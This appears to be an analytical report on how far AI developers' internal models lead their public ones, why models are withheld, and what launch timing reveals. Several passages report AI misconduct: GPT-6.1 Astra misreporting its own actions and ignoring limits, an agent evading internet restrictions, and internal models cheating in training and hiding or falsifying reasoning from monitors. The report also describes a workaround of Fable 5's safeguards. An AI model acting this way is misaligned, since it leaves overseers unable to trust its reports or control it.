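The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* notes that Anthropic's August report stops at 15 July, a month before publication. At the average rate of progress, models would gain about 1.25 ECI points in that month, nearly as much as Model 2's measured lead. The month was also unusual because Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 during it, so by the time readers learned about the gap between Model 2 and July's public models, there was already another public model to compare Model 2 with.

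The report could understate or overstate how far Anthropic's internal models were ahead of its public ones. Anthropic may have trained something stronger than Model 2 by the time the report appeared, or its public models may have caught up. On 1 September, it released Fable 5.1, whose underlying model scored 161.98, only about 0.8 points below Model 2 if Anthropic calculated both scores the same way. By this measure, Model 2 was no longer far ahead of the public models in September, but readers couldn't know whether it was still Anthropic's best model.

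The February report went out of date even faster. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for that month considered models used only internally and named Opus 4.6 as the most capable. But Anthropic began using Mythos Preview internally on 24 February, so anyone who relied on the report in March would have underestimated the company's best model by about 8 points. METR's outside review could not correct this because, as METR pointed out, both documents covered only Opus 4.6 and weaker models.

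Anthropic expects to publish a risk report every three to six months. If each report describes the situation a month before publication, its information will be four to seven months old when the next one replaces it. At 15 points a year, capabilities could advance another 5 to almost 9 points in that time. Anthropic's system cards can fill some of the gap, because its safety policy requires an updated discussion when it releases a significantly more capable model, but they help less with models it doesn't release.

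Press accounts can add errors. SiliconANGLE's article on Model 2 dated Anthropic's disclosure of several hacking incidents to June, but the disclosure came at the end of July. An error of that size in the date a model entered internal use would equal Model 2's entire measured lead.

### Are models staying internal for longer?

On the table's figures, lags have become shorter. The longest complete lags are the oldest, at nine months or more for the first Claude and about seven months for GPT-4. Among the more recent models, only Mythos Preview has a lag with a known start, and a comparable public model followed it after three and a half months.

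That conclusion rests on very few models, and their lags are measured from different starting points. GPT-4's lag starts when training ended, and Mythos Preview's when staff began using an early version. The figures for GPT-2 and o3 start when OpenAI announced them, so the true lags must be longer. The 28 days for GPT-5 and 12 days for Opus 4.6 are also minimums, and the table doesn't rule out months of use before testers received either model. The difference between GPT-4's seven months and GPT-5's 28 days mostly reflects what OpenAI chose to publish.

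Developers now describe models that they don't intend to sell. Mythos Preview was the first model for which Anthropic published a system card without a general release. Four months later, Anthropic reported on Model 2. Neither model has a public release date, so an average of release lags excludes both and does not reflect this change.

If progress speeds up, a shorter lag can also conceal a larger gap in capability than a longer one did. At 15 ECI points a year, seven months of progress amounts to 8.75 points. If progress was only half as fast in GPT-4's time, that model's seven months would have equaled about 4.4 points, and a model held back today would open the same gap in three and a half months. The public waited roughly that long for a model comparable to Mythos Preview. So even if lags have halved, the typical gap in capability might not have changed.

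Direct measurements of the gap exist for only one company and a few dates. Anthropic's strongest known internal model was about 8 points ahead of its strongest public one in early April 2026, about 1.5 points ahead in mid-July and about 0.8 points ahead at the start of September. This decline may reflect the timing of the measurements, because the gap widens whenever a new internal model appears and narrows when a public one catches up. The April measurement came just after a new internal model had appeared and the September one just after a public launch, so they would show a narrowing even if the average gap over the year were constant.

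By November, employees were describing the internal models at both Anthropic and OpenAI as far more powerful than the public ones. If they were right, either the gap had widened again since September or they were referring to research ability, which the index may not measure. They gave no scores or dates, so their accounts are stronger evidence of a large gap than of a growing one. The published evidence is not enough to tell whether the gap is widening.

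### Models that are not in the table

The table can include only models that someone has disclosed. Anthropic says it trains many versions it never intends to release, which is direct evidence that at least one company has undisclosed models. Most of these are probably no better than the models on sale. Developers have little reason to publicise failed experiments, and the unreleased models they describe, such as Mythos Preview, tend to be unusually strong. The disclosed models may therefore make the typical unreleased model look stronger than it is, but they don't show how strong the best undisclosed one might be.

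Timing causes a separate bias, because a model's lag can't be measured until the model is released. Suppose half of all models have a lag of two months and half a lag of eight, so the average is five. Someone who looks only at models that entered internal use in the past six months can measure only the two-month lags, and will calculate an average of two. Recent lags will therefore look short even if nothing has changed, which is another reason to doubt the apparent fall since 2023.

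The table also covers only models from OpenAI and Anthropic, which publish a good deal about their testing. It includes none from Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI or the Chinese developers, and none that a government has built for itself. Lags might be shorter at companies trying to catch up, which have more reason to launch quickly, and much longer for governments, which may never release their models.

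A disclosed model gives a minimum for the developer's capability gap on a given date. In mid-July 2026, Anthropic's gap was at least 1.5 points on its own index, give or take the error in the scores. Adding more disclosed models can't establish a maximum, because the developer could always have been running a stronger model that nobody had mentioned. A rival that wants to plan for the largest plausible gap has to get its upper limit from another source.

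## Why developers withhold models

A developer's reason for withholding a model might help rivals judge how capable the model is. A model withheld because of its hacking ability must be good at hacking, but one withheld because it costs too much to run may be little better than the models already on sale. The table lists nine reasons, the clearest example of each, and what a rival could infer if it knew that this was the real reason.

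| Reason | Clearest example | What a rival could infer |
|---|---|---|
| Danger of misuse | Mythos Preview | High ability in the dangerous field, but not necessarily elsewhere |
| Unreliable behaviour in tests | GPT-6.1 Astra | Little, as weak and strong models can both misbehave |
| Unfinished testing | GPT-5.6 Sol | A launch is probably near |
| Cost of serving | Mythos Preview, in leaked drafts | The model is probably large, but not necessarily much better |
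| Fear of distillation | Mythos Preview, according to outsiders | The developer thinks its outputs are worth copying |
| Advantage in AI research | Model 2, as a possible case | The lead may be growing |
| Commercial timing | Mythos Preview, according to outsiders | The developer thinks it can afford to wait |
| Government restriction | GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 | Officials were worried, with or without good reason |
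| Exploratory model | Model 2 | There may be no lead at all |

Developers have publicly given five of these reasons. Another, the cost of serving a model, became known through a leak. The evidence for distillation, research advantage and commercial timing comes mostly from outsiders. Companies gain little by admitting to these three reasons, which may therefore be more common than companies disclose.

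### How Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview

Mythos Preview leaked in March 2026 because Anthropic's content management system made uploaded files public by default, which exposed nearly 3,000 internal documents. These included two drafts of the same blog post, one using the name Mythos for the model and the other using Capybara, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026).

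In the drafts, Anthropic claimed that the model was far ahead of any other in cybersecurity. It planned to let a few customers test the model's hacking abilities first and then widen access gradually. It also gave cost as a reason for delay. The model was "very expensive for us to serve", and Anthropic wanted to make it much more efficient before any general release.

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, cost was no longer among its reasons for withholding the model. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the model had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, had gone unnoticed for 27 years. Anthropic said it did not plan to make the model generally available. It wanted to sell models of similar strength eventually, but first it had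 to build safeguards that could block their most dangerous outputs, and it would test the safeguards on a weaker model.

Anthropic gave access to Mythos Preview to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. The terms allowed them to use it only for cybersecurity. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use, after which participants would pay $25 per million tokens (small pieces of text) of input and $125 per million of output. Google builds competing frontier models, so at least one rival could test part of what Mythos Preview could do.

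Anthropic said in a footnote to the system card that its decision to restrict the model did not stem from its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own safety rules. It also judged that catastrophic risks remained low. A rival therefore couldn't conclude from the restriction that the model had crossed a known danger threshold.

On 2 June, Anthropic announced in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that it was extending access to about 150 more organisations. It added that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built the safeguards that a general release would need. One week later, it released Fable 5 to the public. The statement and the release can be reconciled, because Anthropic had said that safeguards needed to be both strong and precise, and Fable 5's were strong but imprecise, deliberately blocking many harmless requests. Still, a rival guessing the launch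 date from the 2 June statement would probably have expected a much longer wait.

### Danger or a shortage of chips?

Some outsiders thought Anthropic also lacked the computing power to sell Mythos Preview widely. Stratechery's *Mythos, Muse, and the Opportunity Cost of Compute* argued that the company was already struggling to serve its existing models, and that offering Mythos to flat-fee subscribers would make the shortage much worse. The trade publication R&D World also thought scarcity had probably influenced the decision. It noted that Anthropic had just stopped customers from using their subscriptions with outside agent programs, and that the Claude website had been down for about 27 hours over 90 days (98.73% availability).

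OpenAI was competing with Anthropic for investors' money, so it had its own reason to draw attention to the shortage. After the Mythos announcement, it told investors in a memo that it had added computing capacity faster than Anthropic, according to a Bloomberg report quoted by Stratechery. In *Claude Mythos Delay Sparks Debate on Compute Limits and AI Safety Concerns*, Adepu wrote that OpenAI had blamed the delay itself on a lack of computing power, but the passages of the memo that Stratechery reproduces don't make that claim.

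The danger of hacking explains the terms of access better than a shortage of chips does. A company short of chips can raise its prices or limit how much each customer uses. It doesn't need to vet its customers, restrict them to cybersecurity work, or promise them $100 million of free use.

Cost probably mattered too. When Anthropic restored Fable 5 after a suspension, most subscribers could use it for only half of their weekly allowance, and after a week they had to pay for it separately, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Those limits would do nothing to stop hackers, so they suggest that the model was still expensive to run after Anthropic was satisfied that it had dealt with the danger.

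Marcus, in *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, doubted that there had been much danger. He found it suspicious that Anthropic had called a model too dangerous to release and then sold it two months later with some guardrails added, just as companies were starting to limit their AI budgets. The guardrails matter more than he allows, because they send blocked cybersecurity requests to a weaker model. Anthropic also says it doubled the number of staff working on them in the month before launch. His stronger point is that the company's valuation jumped after it announced the danger, so it had something to gain from sounding alarmed.

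A rival should therefore look for evidence beyond the warning. Anthropic provided some by describing flaws that the software's maintainers had already patched. For many unpatched flaws, it published cryptographic hashes, short codes calculated from a file. Once Anthropic published the details, anyone could use the hashes to check that it had them in April. But R&D World reported that Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute had criticized Anthropic for not saying how often the model raised false alarms or how it compared with the usual tools for finding flaws. Rivals could be fairly sure that Mythos Preview was good at hacking, but they could not tell how much better it was than the alternatives.

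Stratechery suggested that Anthropic also wanted to protect Mythos from distillation. Anthropic had accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to have more than 16 million exchanges with Claude and train their own models on the results. Restricting Mythos to vetted partners would have made such copying much harder. But Anthropic kept selling the models it said these companies were copying, so fear of distillation was evidently not enough by itself to make it withhold a model.

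### How OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex, in October 2026, but said on 28 September that it had shelved the release. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised tasks and telling users what it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). In some tests, the model gave an inaccurate account of its own actions. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* adds that the model did worse than the previous version in two safety evaluations, which OpenAI did not publicly identify.

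In other respects the model had improved. Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn't be trusted* reported that it wrote better than GPT-6 Astra, could handle complex jobs by itself and was less likely to stop before finishing. Jain described a trade-off in which an agent that keeps going when it meets an obstacle will finish more tasks but may also ignore more limits. If the same tendency caused both the improvement and the problem, OpenAI might have to give up some of the improvement to fix the problem. A rival that saw only the model's scores on complex tasks would then overestimate the product OpenAI could eventually sell.

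OpenAI's explanation is fairly credible, because a company trying to impress its rivals would be unlikely to announce that its new model misled users. OpenAI also made the announcement a day before its annual developer conference, where a new model would have attracted a lot of attention. It had halted some training that month after an agent got around its internet restrictions, but it described that decision as separate from the decision to withhold the model.

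Even a rival that believed all of this would learn little about OpenAI's lead. GPT-6.1 Astra might have been only slightly more capable than GPT-6 Astra, and its unreliability made it less useful inside OpenAI because researchers would have to check its reports of its own work. The lead might not stay hidden for long, either. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that OpenAI planned to keep refining the underlying model and possibly use it in later versions of GPT-6.

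### Unfinished tests and government restrictions

Developers sometimes delay a model's wider release because a government asks them to. In June 2026, two White House offices cited security concerns and asked OpenAI to offer GPT-5.6 only to government-approved partners at first. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. About 20 partners received the strongest version, GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI releases its most powerful AI model to just 20 partners* (2026).

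OpenAI agreed, but in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) it objected to making such a process the long-term default, because this would keep the best tools from customers and from people defending computer systems. OpenAI also had its own testing to finish. During the preview, outside experts kept trying to break the safeguards, and OpenAI wanted to find out how often the safeguards interfered with legitimate work. The White House then cleared the model, and OpenAI scheduled its public launch for 9 July (Holmberg, *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay*, 2026). The preview lasted about two weeks.

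The model was strong, but rivals could learn that more easily from OpenAI's published results than from the restriction. OpenAI said Sol was competitive with Mythos Preview on one hacking benchmark while producing about a third as many tokens. It also judged that Sol was below the "critical" level of hacking ability in its safety policy. The government was still developing a framework for testing new models, so the request may have come partly because Sol was the next strong model to arrive.

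A government can restrict a model while revealing little about the danger it sees, as happened with Fable 5. On 12 June, the US government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. The company said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government's letter contained no details of the security concern. Anthropic later traced the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software flaws despite its safeguards. In one case, the model had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw.

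Anthropic then gave the same tasks to weaker models. Several found the same flaws, and every model it tested, including Kimi K2.7 from a Chinese company, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic had an interest in this result because it wanted the government to lift the ban. If the tests were sound, though, a Chinese developer that took the ban as proof of a decisive American lead would have been worrying about a capability that a Chinese model already had.

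### Models kept for research

A developer might also withhold a model because its own researchers can make better use of its chips than customers can. Microsoft has described making a similar choice when it gave some of its capacity to its own products and AI researchers rather than to its cloud business. Stratechery quotes Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, as saying that cloud growth would have exceeded 40% if the cloud business had received all the new AI chips from two recent quarters.

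A developer might withhold a model to use it for its own research. This reason would worry rivals most, because a model that speeds up research can help its developer build the next one. It is also the reason a developer would most want to hide. Model 2, which Anthropic's staff used heavily, might be an example, although Anthropic called it exploratory.

In April, Anthropic said that AI-accelerated research had not caused the unusually large jump in capability to Mythos Preview. It also concluded that the model could not speed up research enough to produce two years of progress in one, though it was less confident about this than it had been for any earlier model. If Anthropic was right, it was not yet using an unreleased model to rapidly widen its lead.

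Rivals learn very little about a model's capability from hearing that it is for research. Developers build exploratory models to try out ideas, many of which presumably fail, so such a model may not be ahead of anything, but it could also be strong. According to Mills, one of Anthropic's mathematicians presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years, with the help of an unreleased research version of Claude. Model 2's measured lead, by contrast, was small.

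### The debate over keeping frontier models internal

By November 2026, employees at Anthropic and OpenAI were debating whether to stop releasing frontier models altogether. More than two dozen people familiar with the discussions told Axios that many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their most powerful internal models, which had become difficult, if not impossible, to control in tests (Mills, 24 November 2026).

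The sources described two main problems. The first is that more capable models are better at finding ways to cheat during reinforcement learning, including by getting around safety restrictions. The second is that the most advanced internal models sometimes hid their written reasoning, which developers have relied on to catch dangerous behaviour, or produced a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them.

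Some insiders thought the companies could solve these problems, while others wanted them to stop training new models. One compromise was to keep the strongest models internal and let customers benefit through products for business, science or mathematics. However, Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* reports researchers' warnings that internal testing and use carry their own risks. Some employees also feared that executives would put profits before safety.

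OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility began in training. The spokesperson added that Anthropic might slow down or hold models back even if that hurt the company, and that it had already delayed the pretraining of one recent model to improve security. Neither reply, as quoted by Axios, indicated how far ahead the internal models were.

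The number of sources makes it likely that the debate was real and widespread. The sources were also criticising their own employers, so they were probably not trying to advertise the models. But they were anonymous, and readers can't tell how many had used the models themselves and how many had only heard about the same few incidents. Their claim that the models were hard to control is also poor evidence of a large lead. GPT-6.1 Astra, for example, was harder to keep within limits than its predecessor but may have been only a modest improvement.

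If the companies kept their best models internal, rivals would learn much less from testing the products they sell. A product built for mathematics, for example, might show nothing about the hidden model's other abilities.

### The pressure to release

Withholding a good model costs its developer a lot of money. The company has already paid to train the model, and it can earn that money back only by selling access or using the model itself. It can also charge extra for having the best model only until competitors catch up. On 2 June, Anthropic predicted that many other companies would have Mythos-class models within six to twelve months. If Anthropic had waited that long to sell one, it would have lost most of the benefit of being first.

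Customers add to the pressure to release, because they can switch to a competitor if a company withholds its best model. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* suggests that regional delays became less common partly because AI companies had turned from research organisations into commercial ones, with more reason to release widely. Anthropic was also a listed company by the time of the November debate, so its executives had to consider public shareholders.

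Investors don't always need to see a release, though. If Marcus is right that Anthropic's valuation jumped after it announced Mythos Preview, the company gained financially from a model that most people could not use. The Decoder expected both Anthropic and OpenAI to time the release of their strongest models to suit their planned stock market listings, which could hurry or delay a launch. Recruitment may also be a reason either to release a model or to withhold it. A famous public model presumably attracts researchers, but they also want chips for their experiments, and Hood said Microsoft was giving computing capacity to the AI researchers it had been hiring.

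These pressures make a long delay more informative when the model would have sold well, because its developer must have either met a serious obstacle or found a better use for the model. A developer gives up little by holding back a mediocre model, so that delay needs no such explanation. A rival would therefore have to know how good the model was before it could interpret the delay.

### Why withholding says so little about a lead

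A developer's decision to withhold a model is weak evidence that the model is far ahead of anything on sale. Suppose, for illustration, that 20% of a developer's new internal models are that far ahead, and that it withholds 90% of these and 60% of the others, most of which are experiments. A rival that hears the developer has withheld a particular model should put the chance that it is far ahead at 27%, only slightly above the original 20%. If the developer withheld just 10% of the others, the chance would be 69%. The first case is probably more realistic, given how many exploratory versions Anthropic trains.

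A developer's stated reason for withholding a model can help outsiders judge whether the model is far ahead, but only if the developer gives it honestly. Suppose, in the first case, that the developer cites danger for 80% of the far-ahead models it withholds and 10% of the ordinary ones. When it cites danger, the chance that the model is far ahead rises to 75%. If it sometimes exaggerates the danger to impress investors, and so cites it for 40% of the ordinary models, the chance is only 43%.

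A developer may also have several true reasons for withholding a model and announce only the one that suits it. In April, Anthropic could truthfully say that Mythos Preview was dangerous without repeating that it was expensive to run. A rival that heard only about the danger might think Anthropic could sell the model as soon as it finished the safeguards.

A model's danger also depends on what it can do, not on how far ahead of its rivals it is. Two companies with equally dangerous models may make different decisions about releasing them. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in the same month that Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview. *How good is Mythos?* estimated that the two models were tied in cybersecurity. If they were, a rival that looked only at the release decisions would have mistaken Anthropic's greater caution for a lead in hacking.

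## Launches timed against rivals as evidence of models held in reserve

A developer's decision to withhold a model is weak evidence of a lead, but its launch dates might be better evidence. Training a frontier model takes months, so a developer that answers a rival's launch within hours or days must already have had the model it launched. Some observers conclude that it was holding a finished model in reserve. When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.6 on the same day as OpenAI's programming model GPT-5.3-Codex, aivancity's *Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex were unveiled on the same day* called the timing "too perfect to be a coincidence".

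The table lists the main cases since 2024. Sora generates video, gpt-oss is a pair of models whose weights anyone can download, and Genie 3 generates virtual worlds that users can explore. Google I/O is Google's annual developer conference.

| Dates | Launches | Days apart | Limits at first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 February 2024 | Google's Gemini 1.5, OpenAI's Sora | 0 | Both for selected users only |
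| 13 and 14 May 2024 | OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google I/O | 1 | GPT-4o's speech came later |
| 5 August 2025 | Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, OpenAI's gpt-oss, Google's Genie 3 | 0 | Genie 3 for a small group only |
| 18 November and 11 December 2025 | Google's Gemini 3 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 | 23 | GPT-5.2 for paying users first |
| 5 February 2026 | Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex | 0 | GPT-5.3-Codex not yet open to outside software |
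| 16 and 23 April 2026 | Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 | 7 | GPT-5.5 for paying users first |
| 9 and 26 June 2026 | Anthropic's Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 | 17 | GPT-5.6 for about 20 partners |
| 1 and 3 September 2026 | Anthropic's Fable 5.1, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra | 2 | Astra for selected organisations first |
| 7 October 2026 | A new interface for OpenAI's GPT-6, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0 | None reported |

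The time between the two launches was too short to train any of the later models, so training must have begun before the rival's launch. This doesn't show that the models were already finished by then, or that developers were holding finished models back.

### Dates that moved

GPT-5.2 is the best-documented case. On 1 December 2025, two weeks after Google released Gemini 3, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a "code red" in a memo to staff. He put more resources into ChatGPT and delayed other projects, including advertising (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI launched GPT-5.2 ten days later.

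OpenAI's executives denied that the model was a response to Gemini. According to Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind*, OpenAI's applications head, Fidji Simo, said the code red had helped with the release but was not why it came out that week. She said OpenAI had been building the model for many months, and some customers had been testing it for "several weeks". Kahn concludes that the model was complete before the memo. Simo had an obvious reason to deny that OpenAI had panicked, but the customers' testing supports her timeline.

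Her account of the date is more doubtful. Before the launch, 9to5Mac relayed a report by Tom Warren of The Verge that OpenAI was aiming for 9 December. According to a copy of his article on Techyes, OpenAI had originally planned to launch later in the month but brought the date forward because of pressure from competitors. If his anonymous sources were right, OpenAI hurried out a model it had already planned to release within weeks. The model launched on 11 December, so the pressure moved the launch by at most 20 days.

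The two launches of 5 February 2026 were closer still. According to ForkLog, both companies had chosen the same date and time, and Anthropic then moved its launch 15 minutes earlier. Anthropic could have done this with some knowledge of its rival's schedule, or a lucky guess, without holding a model in reserve. Both companies also had a reason to launch that week, because they were about to advertise during the Super Bowl the following Sunday, as OODAloop noted.

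A developer can also react to a launch that hasn't happened yet. OpenAI announced GPT-4o the day before Google I/O, a conference whose date everyone in the industry knew (Fortune, 2024). Google posted a video of its own AI assistant about 30 minutes before OpenAI's livestream, according to Mann's *Looks like Google tried to one-up OpenAI*. The order of two launches therefore doesn't show who was reacting to whom. In September 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5.1 two days before GPT-6 Astra came out, but OpenAI had confirmed by 7 August that Astra existed, so Anthropic could have timed its launch to come first.

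### How many coincidences to expect

There seems to be no published statistical study of when AI developers launch their models, but a rough calculation shows how often launches would coincide by chance. If two developers each make ten notable launches a year on random days, there are 100 possible pairs of launches, each with a 1 in 365 chance of falling on the same day. That gives an average of about 0.27 same-day pairs a year, and about 1.4 pairs within two days of each other. With four developers, there are six pairs of developers, so the averages rise to about 1.6 same-day pairs and 8.2 within two days.

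Developers don't choose launch days at random, though. All but two of the dates in the table above fell on a Tuesday, Wednesday or Thursday. Launches presumably also cluster around conferences and in the weeks before holidays. The last row below is based on the assumption that half of each developer's launches fall in the same twelve weeks of the year, which is an invented figure.

| When developers launch | Two developers, same day | Two developers, within two days | Four developers, same day | Four developers, within two days |
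|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any day | 0.27 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 8.2 |
| Tuesday to Thursday only | 0.64 | 1.9 | 3.8 | 11.5 |
| Tuesday to Thursday, half in twelve busy weeks | 0.90 | 2.7 | 5.4 | 16.3 |

If four developers launched only from Tuesday to Thursday, two of them would launch within two days of each other by chance about once a month. If five developers each launched ten times a year at random, three or more would launch in the same week about twice a year. Euronews' *OpenAI, Meta and xAI unleash flurry of new AI models this week* (2026) describes a cluster of that size in July.

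The same-day launches by OpenAI and Anthropic are harder to dismiss. The table lists three, and there was apparently a fourth on 22 September 2026, when *Anthropic and OpenAI announce more powerful (and cheaper) AI models* (Campbell, 2026) reported on both companies. That makes four in fourteen months. If each company had ten launches a year, timed at random between Tuesday and Thursday, we would expect about 0.75 same-day launches over that period, and the chance of four or more would be under 1%.

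The strength of this evidence for deliberate timing depends on which launches count as notable. The four coincidences include a small model and a new interface. If those count, all the other minor launches must count too, and the two companies may then have made about fifteen a year each. If half of these also fell in the busy weeks, the expected number of coincidences rises to 2.4 and the chance of four or more to about 21%. Starting and ending the count at a coincidence also makes the pattern look stronger than it is. The companies may well have timed some of these launches against each other, but the number of coincidences can't establish that.

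### Causes that developers share

Two developers may launch close together because the same outside event, such as the arrival of new chips, affects both. OpenAI trained and ran GPT-5.3-Codex on Nvidia's GB200 systems, according to its *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026). Developers that receive a new generation of chips in the same months may finish their models at about the same time. This could explain two launches in the same season, but it is unlikely to explain two on the same day.

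Deals with chipmakers can also influence launch dates. A week after GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI launched Codex-Spark, a smaller and much faster version. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex‑Spark* (2026) describes it as the first milestone in the company's partnership with the chipmaker Cerebras. OpenAI previewed the model while the two companies were still adding data-centre capacity.

Government decisions explain why, in July 2026, OpenAI opened GPT-5.6 to the public only days after Anthropic relaunched Fable 5. Axios' *GPT-5.6 buzz builds with launch imminent* (2026) expected this to intensify competition, but both companies had been waiting for the US government to lift its restrictions, so neither was free to choose its date. The Commerce Department approved the public launch of GPT-5.6 only after its Center for AI Standards and Innovation had run more tests, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's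 GPT-5.6 launches Thursday after a delay forced by the U.S. government*.

### What a quick answer shows

A quick launch in response to a rival's shows that a developer had a model nearly ready, but a developer that launches often usually will. Ten evenly spaced launches a year are about 36 days apart. If a developer on this schedule can bring any launch forward by ten days, it can respond immediately to about 27% of its rivals' launches without ever holding back a finished model. If it can bring a launch forward by 20 days, the most OpenAI can have managed with GPT-5.2 on Warren's account, it can respond immediately to about 55%.

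A model released to answer a rival may also be weak, or strong only in some areas. On OpenAI's own test of professional tasks, GPT-5.2 matched or beat human experts 70.9% of the time, against 53.3% for Gemini 3 Pro. But the two models tied at 62 on a coding index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, according to *OpenAI's Answer to Gemini 3*. On Epoch AI's index, GPT-5.2 scored 157 and Gemini 3 Pro 153, a lead equal to about three months of progress at 15 points a year. In *GPT-5.2 Is Frontier Only For The Frontier*, Mowshowitz did not expect the model to solve the problems behind the code red, and noted that OpenAI planned to try again a month later with GPT-5.3.

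This suggests that OpenAI did not have a much stronger model ready to sell in December 2025, since the code red would have been a good time to release one. It did have the model that had done well on Olympiad problems that summer, but a model that is excellent at mathematics may not be a good product.

The launches of February 2026 were no stronger evidence of a large reserve. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 56.8% on SWE-Bench Pro, a programming benchmark, up from its predecessor's 56.4%, though it improved much more on Terminal-Bench 2.0, from 64.0% to 77.3%. Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.6* gives Anthropic's model 156 points, one fewer than GPT-5.2, which had already been on sale for eight weeks.

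Sora and GPT-5.6 show that a developer can announce a model before it has a product to sell. OpenAI presented Sora on the same day that Google announced Gemini 1.5, but did not release Sora to the public until December 2024. The two models also hardly competed, since Sora made videos and Gemini 1.5 mainly analysed long documents and recordings.

GPT-5.6 was a more direct response to a rival model. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI introduces GPT-5.6 to challenge Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that it could beat Mythos 5 at some coding tasks. On one coding benchmark, GPT-5.6's strongest setting scored 91.9%, compared with 88.0% for Mythos 5. But when the model became available to the public, Techzine wrote in *GPT-5.6 now widely available* that OpenAI did not yet seem able to match Fable 5, and that GPT-6 might be the true response.

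Developers can also improve their scores at short notice without a better model. GPT-5.6 came with a "max" setting, which lets the model spend longer on a task, and an "ultra" mode, which runs several copies in parallel. If a developer adds settings like these after a rival's launch, the rival may mistake extra computing power for a hidden model.

吕 (2026) explained in *一个抢入口一个拼低价，两大模型厂商同日上新* that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was trying to push the frontier with its same-day launch in October 2026. OpenAI mainly added an interface that builds charts, forms and small tools for the user. Anthropic launched Haiku 5.5, a small model for frequent, simple tasks that cost 90% less than the previous version for shorter requests.

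A quick response to a rival's launch also doesn't show how long a developer had been holding the model back. GPT-5.2 launched 102 days after its training data ended, based on the cutoff date of 31 August 2025 reported by VentureBeat. That time includes further training and testing as well as any deliberate delay, and outsiders can't tell how long each took. Fable 5.1 came out between two and three months after its training data ended, so GPT-5.2's interval was not suspiciously long.

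It may be more revealing when a developer badly needs to answer a rival's launch and doesn't. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, promised Gemini 3.5 Pro for June 2026. The Standard's *Google announces Gemini 4 flagship AI model after months of delays* reported that Google never released it, and fell behind while Anthropic and OpenAI kept launching new models. On 30 September, Google announced a larger model, Gemini 4 Argon, for selected cybersecurity partners, with no date for a public release. Google may have had a strong model that summer that it thought too dangerous or too expensive to sell, but it's hard to believe that it had one ready to launch.

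### Rushed launches and held ones

GPT-4o looks much more like a rushed launch than the release of a model held in reserve. A developer with a finished model in reserve should already have completed its tests and prepared its servers, while one that rushes has to skip or postpone something. Members of OpenAI's safety team felt pressure to finish their tests for catastrophic risks in one week to meet the launch date, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni*, which cites the Washington Post. OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party before those tests began.

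OpenAI replied that it "didn't cut corners", and a team member said practice runs had left enough time, Futurism reported. Outside experts had also been testing the model since March. But other parts of the launch were unfinished too. At first, users could get only text from the model, and *Faster, Cheaper Multimodality* reports that speech was due in the following weeks and images later. Palazzolo and Huang report in *OpenAI’s Impressive Engineering Feat with GPT-4o AKA ‘Her’* that OpenAI's planned search product and its next big model, GPT-5, were not ready either. OpenAI seems to have launched what it could finish in time.

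The gpt-oss models are a better example of a held launch, but nobody had to infer the delay from their release on the same day as Claude Opus 4.1. OpenAI had publicly postponed them twice in the summer of 2025, the second time for more safety tests.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said the company had delayed Muse, an app that carries out tasks for its users, for several months to work on safety and security. *Meta says its new AI models on par with OpenAI, Anthropic*, in The Straits Times, cites a New York Times report that he then sped up the launch because a start-up called Instinct had become popular. Safety work may therefore leave a developer with unreleased capabilities that it never planned to hold in reserve, and a rival's popularity may tempt it to end that work early.

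Missing features are not a reliable sign that a launch was rushed. OpenAI launched GPT-5.3-Codex without API access because it was still working out how to provide that safely. But rivals that mistake a rushed launch for the release of a model held in reserve will overestimate what the developer is still hiding and overlook the risk that it has tested too little.

### Why answering launches encourages reserves

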